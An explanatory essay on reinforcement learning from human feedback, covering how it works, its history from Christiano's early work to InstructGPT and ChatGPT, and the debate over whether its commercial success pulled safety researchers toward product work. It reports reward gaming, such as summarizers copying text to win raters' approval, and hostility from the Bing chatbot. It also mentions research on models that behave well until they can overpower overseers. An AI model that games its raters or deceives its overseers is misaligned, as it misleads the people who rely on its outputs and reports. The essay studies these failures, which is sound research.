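# How RLHF's Commercial Success Changed Alignment Research and Where Its Researchers Work

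## How RLHF went from alignment research to a commercial product

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to score well with the second. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form in 2017. They worked on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including where those people cannot check its work. Five years later OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and the method became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. People who worry about AI safety have argued ever since over whether this was good for their field.

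### One comparison, step by step

Developers first train a large language model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, a stage they call pretraining. Pretraining alone does not make the model an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, what a certain list in a piece of code was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question had come from an exam. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model more useful, and RLHF is one part of it.

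Suppose a model gives two answers to the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" Answer A explains that yeast gives off gas and the dough traps it. Answer B reads "Why does cake rise? Why do muffins rise?" A paid rater reads both and picks A, and that choice is the only feedback the rater gives. Scores out of ten would carry more information in principle, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried them and gave them up, partly because raters' scores drifted as the model changed.

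The choice goes into a dataset that trains the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The number means nothing by itself. What matters is the gap between two of them, which converts into a probability:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$ to that prompt, and $e$ is the constant 2.718…. The sign $\succ$ means that the rater prefers the answer on its left, so $P$ is the predicted probability that the rater picks A. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the points gap between two players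 predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B, but the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The gap is −0.3, so the model predicts a 43% chance that the rater picks A. Training adjusts the model to reduce $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. This penalty is large when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. After thousands of comparisons, the scores might be 1.6 and −0.6. The gap is then 2.2, and the model predicts a 90% chance that the rater picks A.

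The next stage updates the language model. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO in the early language work) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human takes part in this stage, so training can run for many more rounds than there are human labels. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million rounds with at most 60,000 human labels for a task.

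Left to itself, the model would drift toward whatever odd strings the reward model happens to overrate. So developers subtract a charge for drifting:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

$R$ is the reward the model trains on, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it now gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave that answer before this stage began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. If the yeast answer scores 1.6 and has become twenty times as likely, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3, which leaves a reward of about 1.3.

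In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of summarization models, each optimized harder against the same reward model. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. A reward model learns to predict some raters' preferences from a narrow sample of their choices, and enough optimization leads to summaries for which those predictions are wrong.

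### From a blog to GPT-3

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, a researcher with a doctorate in learning theory, dates his first post on the idea to 2015. He was then writing a blog on "AI control" with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. He later told Daniel Filan in an interview that he was worried about a world where machines do nearly all the important thinking and are not trying to do what people want. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, a copy of one of his early essays, proposes training an evaluator to predict human ratings and using it to train a question-answering system, with both learning in parallel. It suggests that comparisons might work better than scores because they can grow stricter as the system improves. Christiano saw human judgement as so expensive that researchers could hardly begin experiments on the control methods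 that relied on it.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback for a first test, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. The resulting paper, written with Jan Leike, Shane Legg and others, covered Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its behavior. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

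Researchers at the time presented RLHF as safety work, not product work. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) introduced it as a step toward safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's announcement also described it as representative of the safety team's work and invited readers to apply for jobs.

Applying RLHF to language came next, and it took longer than Christiano had hoped. A prototype in mid-2017 looked too weak to be worth scaling up. Around then Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI, convinced that language models were the most important place to study the problem, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on them. The team's first RLHF results, by Ziegler and colleagues, used GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a story more cheerfully or more vividly. When the goal was vividness, people preferred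 the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

Summaries went wrong in a more interesting way. The tuned model became what the paper calls a "smart copier". It lifted whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news stories, and raters still preferred the results to summaries written by people. Copied sentences are usually true, and a rater in a hurry can check for copying quickly. The team had wanted good summaries and had rewarded something that was easy to approve. (The same paper reports a bug that reversed the sign of the reward overnight. Raters had instructions to mark down sexual content severely, so the model learned to write nothing else, and the researchers found out when they woke up.)

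Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. In a 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues on the OpenAI team, by then called Reflection, fixed much of this by collecting labels in batches and staying in close contact with the raters. People preferred their small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

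The team's work then divided. According to Christiano, the method now seemed ready for production, and some of the team began putting it into production. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Others turned to tasks where people need an AI's help to judge the answer. Christiano returned to theory at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had by then joined OpenAI, took over Christiano's team.

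### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The production effort led to InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022 as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, with Lowe and Leike as leads. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which went into a training set of some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was much faster than showing the contractors one pair at a time. The final reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers of OpenAI's paid interface for developers.

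Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining had taken. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was more cost-effective for their customers' uses than training larger ones, which gave alignment research a strong commercial argument.

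The safety gains were less consistent than the gains in helpfulness. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as much when given no such instruction, and considerably more when told to be toxic. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias. OpenAI had told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

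ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Christiano believes that yet another group built it, led by John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist. He thinks Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without the alignment team. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT brought in around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and credited most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thinks ordinary training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. A year after ChatGPT's release, *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) surveyed whether openly available models were catching up.

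### What the safety researchers were after

The researchers were worried about AI that outthinks its raters, and they knew that RLHF only works where a rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. They wanted it to be a first step toward what the field now calls scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided.

Researchers had already proposed several such methods by 2018. In debate, which Irving proposed, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges the argument, which may be easier than judging the question itself. In amplification, which Christiano favoured, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants, and a new model learns from the combined result. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI systems they have already trained to help them evaluate the next one. This method builds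 on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), which divides the alignment problem into learning what the user wants and learning how to get it. All of these methods need a model that can learn from scarce, expensive human judgements, and most need it to do so in language. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with methods that relied on it.

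The papers support his account of the motive. Ziegler and colleagues call their work a step toward debate and amplification. Stiennon and colleagues write that they are "particularly interested" in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and they warn that the mistakes of stronger systems will be harder to spot than an error in a summary. But the commercial value was already known. Three years before ChatGPT, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning from human preferences in language was important "both from a capability and safety perspective", and they gave dialogue as a case where it would matter.

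### Three activities, one name

By now "working on RLHF" can describe at least three jobs, and much of the later argument goes astray by running them together.

Companies tune a product by collecting comparisons on the things customers ask for and training the model until customers like its answers. Ouyang and colleagues tried to distinguish their work from this in a footnote, writing that companies commonly fine-tune on human data to do well at their own use case, not to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. The purposes differ, but the procedure is much the same. OpenAI trained InstructGPT largely on customers' prompts and judged it mainly by how well raters liked its answers to other customers' prompts.

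Method research makes the loop cheaper, more stable or more faithful to the raters. Examples include the batched labelling of 2020 and direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 technique that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Such advances help anyone who trains a model, whatever their reason.

Research on RLHF's failures studies what happens when a model optimises its reward too hard, or learns to please a rater who can't see the mistake. Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimisation experiment is an early example. Christiano defends his work on RLHF as groundwork for harder problems, but he rejects treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. He says researchers have to justify work in the area by the failures it addresses.

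A single paper can do all three, and the 2019 paper nearly does. Searching paper titles for "RLHF" will not distinguish the three, and neither will job titles or budget lines.

Post-training methods have also changed. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists DPO among several methods that do not use a learned reward. Often the rater is now another model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that shows a model a conversation and two possible replies, names a principle, and asks it to answer only A or B to indicate which reply fits the principle better. This resembles what advocates of scalable oversight had planned, except that they hoped AI would help human judges, and here it replaces them. For mathematics and programming, developers in 2026 rely heavily on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its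 tests. These rewards remove the need for hurried raters, but they don't work for a research plan or a piece of advice, where somebody still has to decide what counts as good.

### Four claims in dispute

The debate over how RLHF's success affected alignment research centers on four claims. Critics make the first three and defenders make the fourth, but all four could be true.

1. Talent moved toward products. On this view, people who had come to work on long-term safety ended up in product-adjacent work, whose results go directly into something a company is about to sell. It isn't enough to show that they took such jobs; they must also have been likely to do something more useful for safety otherwise.
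2. Research narrowed. Behavioural training, which rewards or corrects what a model visibly does, crowded out other approaches, among them interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A field can grow quickly in one direction without shrinking in the others, so shares and totals may give different answers.
3. Companies counted tuning as safety spending. If the work that makes a chatbot pleasant to use also appears in the accounts as investment in safety, a company can look generous while paying for what it would have bought anyway. Critics call this safety-washing.
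4. Researchers gained influence and access. Because their method made money, the defenders argue, safety researchers got a say in company decisions, bigger budgets, and the chance to experiment on frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. For this to weigh against the other three, the researchers must have used that position to change a decision or find something out that they could not have managed from outside.

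## The arguments for and against, premise by premise

Critics usually combine two complaints, that talent moved toward products and that research narrowed, into one argument. In this account, RLHF made chatbots sellable, so companies paid for more of it. Researchers took the jobs, newcomers learned whatever the jobs required, and fewer people worked on the harder problems. Each step depends on an assumption that the previous step doesn't establish.

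1. RLHF made money. It has to have been RLHF in particular. If a company could have built an equally popular chatbot by training a model to imitate good answers, the money and the jobs would have come anyway.
2. Companies spent the money on more work of this kind, and they hired safety researchers to do it. A company that wants a more agreeable chatbot can also hire ordinary machine-learning engineers, in which case nobody leaves alignment research.
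3. Researchers and newcomers took the jobs because of RLHF's success. Someone who would have joined an AI company regardless doesn't count, and neither does someone who would otherwise have gone into advertising.
4. The harder problems ended up with fewer people than they would otherwise have had. A smaller share of a bigger field isn't enough.

The critics use "harder problems" to mean, roughly, whatever goes wrong once a model can fool or outthink its raters. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a point at which a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many kinds of new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. He reviewed the field's research proposals and concluded that the field was neglecting this problem.

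Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 24%. That is a little unfair to the critics, since each step can be partly true. RLHF might account for only half of the money and a tenth of the career changes and still have caused a small loss.

### Why critics expected the easy work to win

One version of the argument predates ChatGPT by two years. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 on how much they help to keep AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, got 1, while interpretability got 8. He called these scores entirely subjective. He also scored how neglected each area was, giving preference learning 5 for 2015, 1 for 2020 and a forecast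 of 0 for 2030. He reasoned that advertisers have always wanted to know what people like, and that any advance would most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to sell them things. A safety researcher who worked on preference learning would be doing work that industry was going to pay for anyway.

Critch thought the same of alignment research more broadly. He also raised the more serious objection that progress in alignment lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves society less time to negotiate treaties about them.

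Christiano disputed this in the comments, where he and Critch disagreed about how companies decide when to release a system. Critch assumed, more or less, that a company releases a system once it is reliable enough. Research on reliability then only brings the date forward, and the public gets a system no more reliable than it would have got later. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, such as 4 for reliability and 6 for speed. If research raises reliability to 6, the company can release at a speed of 4, and the public gets a slower but more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other factors in real decisions that it is roughly right to treat it as the only one. Neither had data on how companies make these decisions. Another commenter,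 Rohin Shah, pointed out that regulators will need ways to turn demands into a training signal, for example that chatbots almost never pass themselves off as human, and that preference learning is one source of such methods.

Critch's argument supports a charge of wasted effort better than it supports the four-step story. If industry was always going to pay for preference learning, safety researchers could have spent 2017 to 2020 on something else. But then companies would also have hired for this work without them, and the pull on later researchers would have been much the same. His other forecasts complicate matters too. He expected interpretability to go from 6 for neglect in 2020 to 2 in 2030, because companies would need to understand their systems in order to develop them. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, would barely move, from 8 to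 7. So he expected commercial demand to reach some of the work he valued and miss the rest. (He returned to the theme in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, in 2024, where he urged researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. He had no simple rule for telling which areas are safe to advance.)

Others in the field want only a division of labour. They argue that product teams will get RLHF working because they can't sell anything otherwise, so the few safety researchers should work on the ways it will fail, such as a model learning to do whatever earns good ratings. People who defend the early work on RLHF often agree that safety researchers now have little reason to keep refining the plain method, except in projects a company wouldn't bother with. For example, Redwood Research, a non-profit, tried to get a reward model's error rate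 extremely low, far past the point where a customer would notice further improvement.

John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that people who work on problems that yield results quickly tend to stay in the field, until most of the field is doing such work. He illustrates this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows where people can't check. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results. He stays because funders can see those results, though nobody can easily measure whether they will help humanity survive.

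Wentworth applies the same reasoning to companies. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first, and also needs a safety strategy, consults two experts. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other holds a view that permits racing "if you squint just right". The company adopts the second view as policy, in a version even friendlier to racing than the expert's own. Wentworth also describes a researcher who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to approach it, goes back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards.

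This supports the story about RLHF less than it seems to, because Alice gives up and Bob thrives before any company has offered either of them a job. If Wentworth is right about selection, the field would have drifted toward tractable work even without ChatGPT, and the money at most sped up the drift. He mainly blames recruitment through effective-altruism student clubs and proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. He assumes that most of the field is avoiding the real problems and links to other essays for the argument. One later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth objects to is people correctly choosing problems they can make progress on. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

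Bob was working on debate, which Wentworth treats as the easy option, while Christiano and Irving saw it as one of the harder things RLHF was meant to lead to. The two sides disagree about which problems are harder, and anyone counting researchers has to settle that first.

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether to work at a frontier AI company, he always says no. He thinks most of the safety work on offer either improves the next product or helps excuse building it, so the company has no need to force safety researchers to do capabilities research. His first example is RLHF, which he calls "a major breakthrough for marketable chatbots". He also cites tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers can also use as training targets. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, makes a related complaint that the "financial sidequest" of building products complicates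 learning how to align AI. Rogero credits the companies with a good share of the world's interpretability research, but he doubts that one more researcher would add much.

He also argues for the claim that the displacement argument most needs, which is that anyone good enough for a frontier company to hire as a researcher is probably good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere. He lists places to apply. His claim seems plausible as a judgement of ability, but it doesn't show that those places have the money to hire everyone he would send them. If no one else would pay a capable researcher to work on the harder problems, a company that hires that person takes little away from work on them.

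### Christiano's case for building the basic version first

Christiano published his defence two months after ChatGPT came out. He starts from the premise that fields usually make progress by solving the problems in front of them one at a time. A researcher who wants to study a subtle failure of RLHF will convince few people if nobody has built RLHF, let alone seen the failure. Building it also shows which worries were real. By his account, much of the older alignment research mattered only if RLHF needed an impossible number of human judgements. Once it turned out not to, people could drop that work and study the ways RLHF does fail.

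He also argues that RLHF shares components with debate and recursive reward modelling, so a team with a working RLHF system already has much of what it needs to try either one.

Another argument for working on RLHF is that it gives alignment researchers practice at engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thinks some of those plans are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers with experience of building complicated things in small steps can do it. He worries that a community that avoids anything that might make AI useful, and perhaps avoids engineering altogether, will have no idea how to implement its own proposals.

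The critics' best reply is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to stop doing things that look bad but leaves alone bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or produce this failure on purpose by using weak raters to train a model and stronger ones to check the results. He also doubts that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions. He thinks they would have used another quick fix or adopted RLHF later, when it was easier. His doubt matters for the claim that RLHF narrowed research, which often assumes that an embarrassing chatbot would have pushed its makers toward fundamental research, though companies do not have a strong record of responding that way.

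Christiano does not count all RLHF work as alignment work. He would count work on failures too rare or too serious to learn about from ordinary use, on getting correct answers where raters can't judge them, and on cases where a model seems to know something it doesn't report. He also wants researchers to deliberately create small examples of the behaviour people fear, such as a model that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer. His list doesn't include raising customers' ratings of everyday answers. One commenter objected that a convincing example of a dangerous model would need some of the abilities that make it dangerous, so researchers would end up advancing those abilities too. Christiano replied that researchers can give a weak model the same motive and pair it with an even weaker overseer.

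This defence also rests on a forecast that RLHF would lead to further useful research, and Christiano, the method's main defender, is fairly hard on himself about how that turned out. He thinks the strongest argument that the work didn't help is that most of the follow-up research didn't go well with models of GPT-3's strength. He had expected debate and related methods to get interesting with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suit small models. He thinks the best argument that the work did harm is that people who cared about safety helped to train large language models at all, which has little to do with RLHF as a method. This is close to the critics' complaint about talent.

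### Was it RLHF that made the money?

The critic Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, attributed most of ChatGPT's effect on investment to RLHF. His debate with Christiano is the most detailed test of the argument's first step.

Habryka thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also didn't think RLHF was bound to happen anyway, because the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, whereas earlier models were for developers, and had made it very easy to try. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, and found out all at once.

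OpenAI happened to release two models that allow a nearly controlled comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head results in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models may have had different training data.

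Habryka's counterexample came a few weeks later, when Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and soon became strikingly hostile to users. An outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. One reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 never did, even though that model had no RLHF.

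A commenter suggested that the two comparisons can be reconciled if RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does much more to prevent terrible ones. Tests of average quality would then show a small gap, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot would see a large one. This seems the most likely explanation, though it rests on two awkward comparisons and a guess about Microsoft. It would mean that RLHF did make investment arrive sooner, but that imitation plus a year or so of patching might have attracted it too.

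How much the money affected the pace of AI is a separate question. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

Habryka also complained that for two years people working on RLHF had told him both that their work made a difference because others probably wouldn't do it, and that a lack of RLHF wasn't holding back commercial products. As he remembered it, Christiano had reasoned that if RLHF were a commercial bottleneck, more people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka thought ChatGPT had proved that wrong, because RLHF had been a bottleneck and hardly anyone outside the safety researchers' own circle had been working on it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually. Another commenter argued that either somebody would have developed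 RLHF anyway, so the safety researchers achieved nothing, or nobody would have, so they are to blame for the consequences. Christiano's answer is that doing something earlier and in a cleaner form has effects of its own, as it does in most of science. That seems right, but it also limits both the good and the harm to the effects of having RLHF a few years earlier.

The critics' arguments also conflict with each other. Critch thinks industry would have paid for RLHF work regardless, while Habryka thinks it would have come noticeably later without safety researchers. No one can fully accept both views. Christiano cites John Schulman as someone who would have developed RLHF independently, but that example doesn't settle the question. Habryka points out that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stopped if someone had told him forcefully enough that he was removing an obstacle to commercial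 AI. Christiano doubts Schulman would have stopped, because he thinks Schulman wants to make useful things.

### When companies adopt a method because it pays

Some defenders of RLHF think its commercial value is the best thing about it. Researchers call whatever a developer must give up to make a system aligned the alignment tax, and they have long worried that a company under pressure won't accept it. AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) proposes looking for methods where the tax is below zero, so that the aligned system is also the more capable one. RLHF is its main example. Every leading company uses RLHF, including some that don't appear to care much about alignment, because a chatbot without it can't compete. The essay also cites 2022 results from Anthropic, in which this kind of training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters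 somewhat less capable.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers who live on grants. About 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. They had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work than the survey found. So at least among researchers outside the big companies, doing this work carried less stigma than they supposed.

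One objection is that companies may adopt only part of RLHF. A commenter on the essay pointed out that RLHF trains a model both to be more helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and that a company which told its raters to reward only helpfulness would probably get a more capable product. On that view, harmlessness is still an alignment tax. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT fit this view fairly well, since they put helpfulness first when contractors produced the training data. Another commenter noted that a method can make today's systems both safer and more useful even if a safe superhuman system remains much harder to build than a dangerous one.

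In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger argues that partial alignment can make dangerous deployment more likely. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, since it doesn't do what people want. As alignment improves, the system becomes worth a great deal of money while it is still untrustworthy, a stage Krueger calls the ditch of danger. Someone who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has every incentive to deploy it, because the rest of the world carries nearly all of the risk. RLHF might get a company into the ditch, but getting across would require methods that work where customers can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. The adoption argument therefore explains why behavioural training spread so fast, but gives much less reason to expect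 the methods needed next to do the same.

### Displacement, growth and the missing comparison

Suppose RLHF did earn the money, and companies spent some of it on safety researchers. Whether this hurt work on the harder problems depends on where those researchers came from.

Joe Carlsmith's case is useful because he explained his decision publicly. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, writing about AI systems that seek power or deceive their overseers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He acknowledges the main objection to this work, which is that most of the risk of catastrophe may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case improving it does little. He also calls the charge that Anthropic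 is absorbing too much of the field's talent "a real concern", but he still chose to join.

Carlsmith's move is a strong example of the third step, because he left a paid job outside the companies, on the harder problems, to work on a commercial model. But RLHF's earnings weren't what attracted him. He thought the work was important and that he was well suited to it, and he wanted to see first hand what he had been writing about. He also hoped to work more closely with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. A frontier company would have offered all of this however it had trained its chatbot. People like him were drawn by frontier work, and RLHF contributed only by helping to pay for it.

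AI companies were also attracting safety researchers before RLHF made money. OpenAI was advertising for them in 2017, when RLHF could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip but brought in no revenue. Some of the people who later took jobs in post-training would surely have joined the same companies to do other work. Others had never thought about alignment before ChatGPT and entered the field because of it.

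Critics and defenders of RLHF can easily argue from different figures. In a hypothetical field, 60 of 100 researchers work on harder problems in 2021, and 120 of 400 do in 2026. A critic will point out that the share has halved, while a defender will reply that the number has doubled. Neither figure measures RLHF's effect, because both compare 2026 with 2021. Measuring it would require a comparison with a 2026 in which RLHF never took off, which nobody can observe.

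| Invented field | Researchers | Share on harder problems | Number on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 2026, as it happened | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| 2026 without RLHF's success, if the field had grown slowly | 160 | 55% | 88 |
| 2026 without RLHF's success, if the field had grown fast anyway | 320 | 50% | 160 |

If the field would otherwise have grown slowly, RLHF's success gave the harder problems 32 extra people. If general alarm about AI would have filled the field regardless, it cost them 40. The observed numbers are the same in both cases. In general, write $N$ for the size of the field and $s$ for the share on harder problems, and $N'$ and $s'$ for what they would have been without RLHF's success. The harder problems gained people only if

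$$\frac{N}{N'} > \frac{s'}{s}$$

That is, the field must have grown by a larger factor than the share shrank, both compared with what would have happened otherwise. In the slow-growth case, the field is 2.5 times as large as it would have been, and the share is smaller by a factor of about 1.8. In the fast-growth case, the field is 1.25 times as large, and the share is smaller by a factor of about 1.7.

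Counting heads also assumes that researchers are interchangeable, which hardly anyone in this argument believes. Wentworth thinks only a few people can make progress on the core problems. If five of the original 60 were such people and three of them left to improve a chatbot, 60 newcomers might not make up for the loss. Christiano, by contrast, expects most of the useful safety work to come from people studying systems that are close to being dangerous, because only those systems will show the interesting failures. If access to strong models made each researcher a third more productive, that alone would cancel the loss of 40 in the fast-growth case.

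### What would tell the two sides apart

Since nobody can observe the other 2026, the evidence has to come from the places where the two accounts predict different things.

One way to test the critics' claim is to look at where companies find their safety staff. If the critics are right, established researchers drop unfinished work on harder problems when they join companies, and outside organizations have money and posts they can't fill. If companies instead recruit mainly from ordinary machine learning, and outside groups turn away many more good applicants than they can afford to hire, then hiring has mostly enlarged the field. Career histories and records of where rejected applicants went could settle this, but total headcounts can't.

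The timing of researchers' topic choices would help separate Wentworth's mechanism from the effect of money. If newcomers were already choosing quick, tractable topics in 2020 and 2021, ChatGPT didn't start the trend. A sharp shift in 2023 toward whatever the companies were hiring for would be much better evidence for the critics, particularly if people already in the field shifted too.

How individual topics fared also matters. Critch predicted that interpretability would attract commercial interest and that agent foundations would attract very little. If both shrank in absolute terms while post-training grew, RLHF's success probably did crowd out other work. If interpretability boomed and agent foundations stayed small, it would seem more likely that companies pay for whichever kinds of alignment research they can use. That would also narrow the field, but in a different way from the one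 critics of RLHF usually describe.

The defenders' case depends on what the researchers did once hired. Christiano's argument requires that they moved on from RLHF to work on debate, tasks that raters can't judge, or deliberate examples of deception. If they spent their time getting the next model ready for release, Rogero's description is more accurate, however sincerely they took the job.

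## Publication counts: did research narrow?

If RLHF's success narrowed alignment research, the narrowing should be visible in published papers. Between 2024 and 2026, several people counted those papers, usually with a language model to help sort them by topic. They used different samples and categories, and most weren't asking about RLHF. Their counts still rule out one version of the critics' account, that interpretability research shrank while post-training research grew.

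### What three companies published

The narrowing claim is mainly about companies that sell chatbots. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Delaney, Guest and Williams wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

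The review covered papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They came from links on the companies' websites and from a preprint server search for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. The review included a paper if it could help developers build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. That left 80 papers, each assigned to the one category that fit it best.

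Thirty-one of the 80 papers (39%) were about "enhancing human feedback", and 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations. Another 10 dealt with robustness, or how well a system handles unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 with tests for dangerous properties. The other 11 covered five topics. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of AI systems that interact with each other, or on control, which aims to prevent a model from doing damage even if the model is misaligned.

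The category behind the 39% figure is much wider than product tuning, though a critic of RLHF could easily quote the figure as if it measured only that. The category includes ordinary RLHF and Anthropic's constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles. It also includes debate, amplification, and experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, the sort of work Christiano hoped RLHF would lead to. Whether the figure supports him or the critics depends on whether most of the 31 papers were about debate and related methods or about getting chatbots to please customers. Delaney and colleagues didn't split the category, but they published the list of papers, so anyone could.

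Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, also criticized the count in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study. He wrote that the count had missed about half of his team's output. He thought the human-feedback category had a "very wide scope" and took in basically any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts as substantial as some Anthropic posts the study had counted, and two more papers that would qualify if the interpretability category were equally wide.

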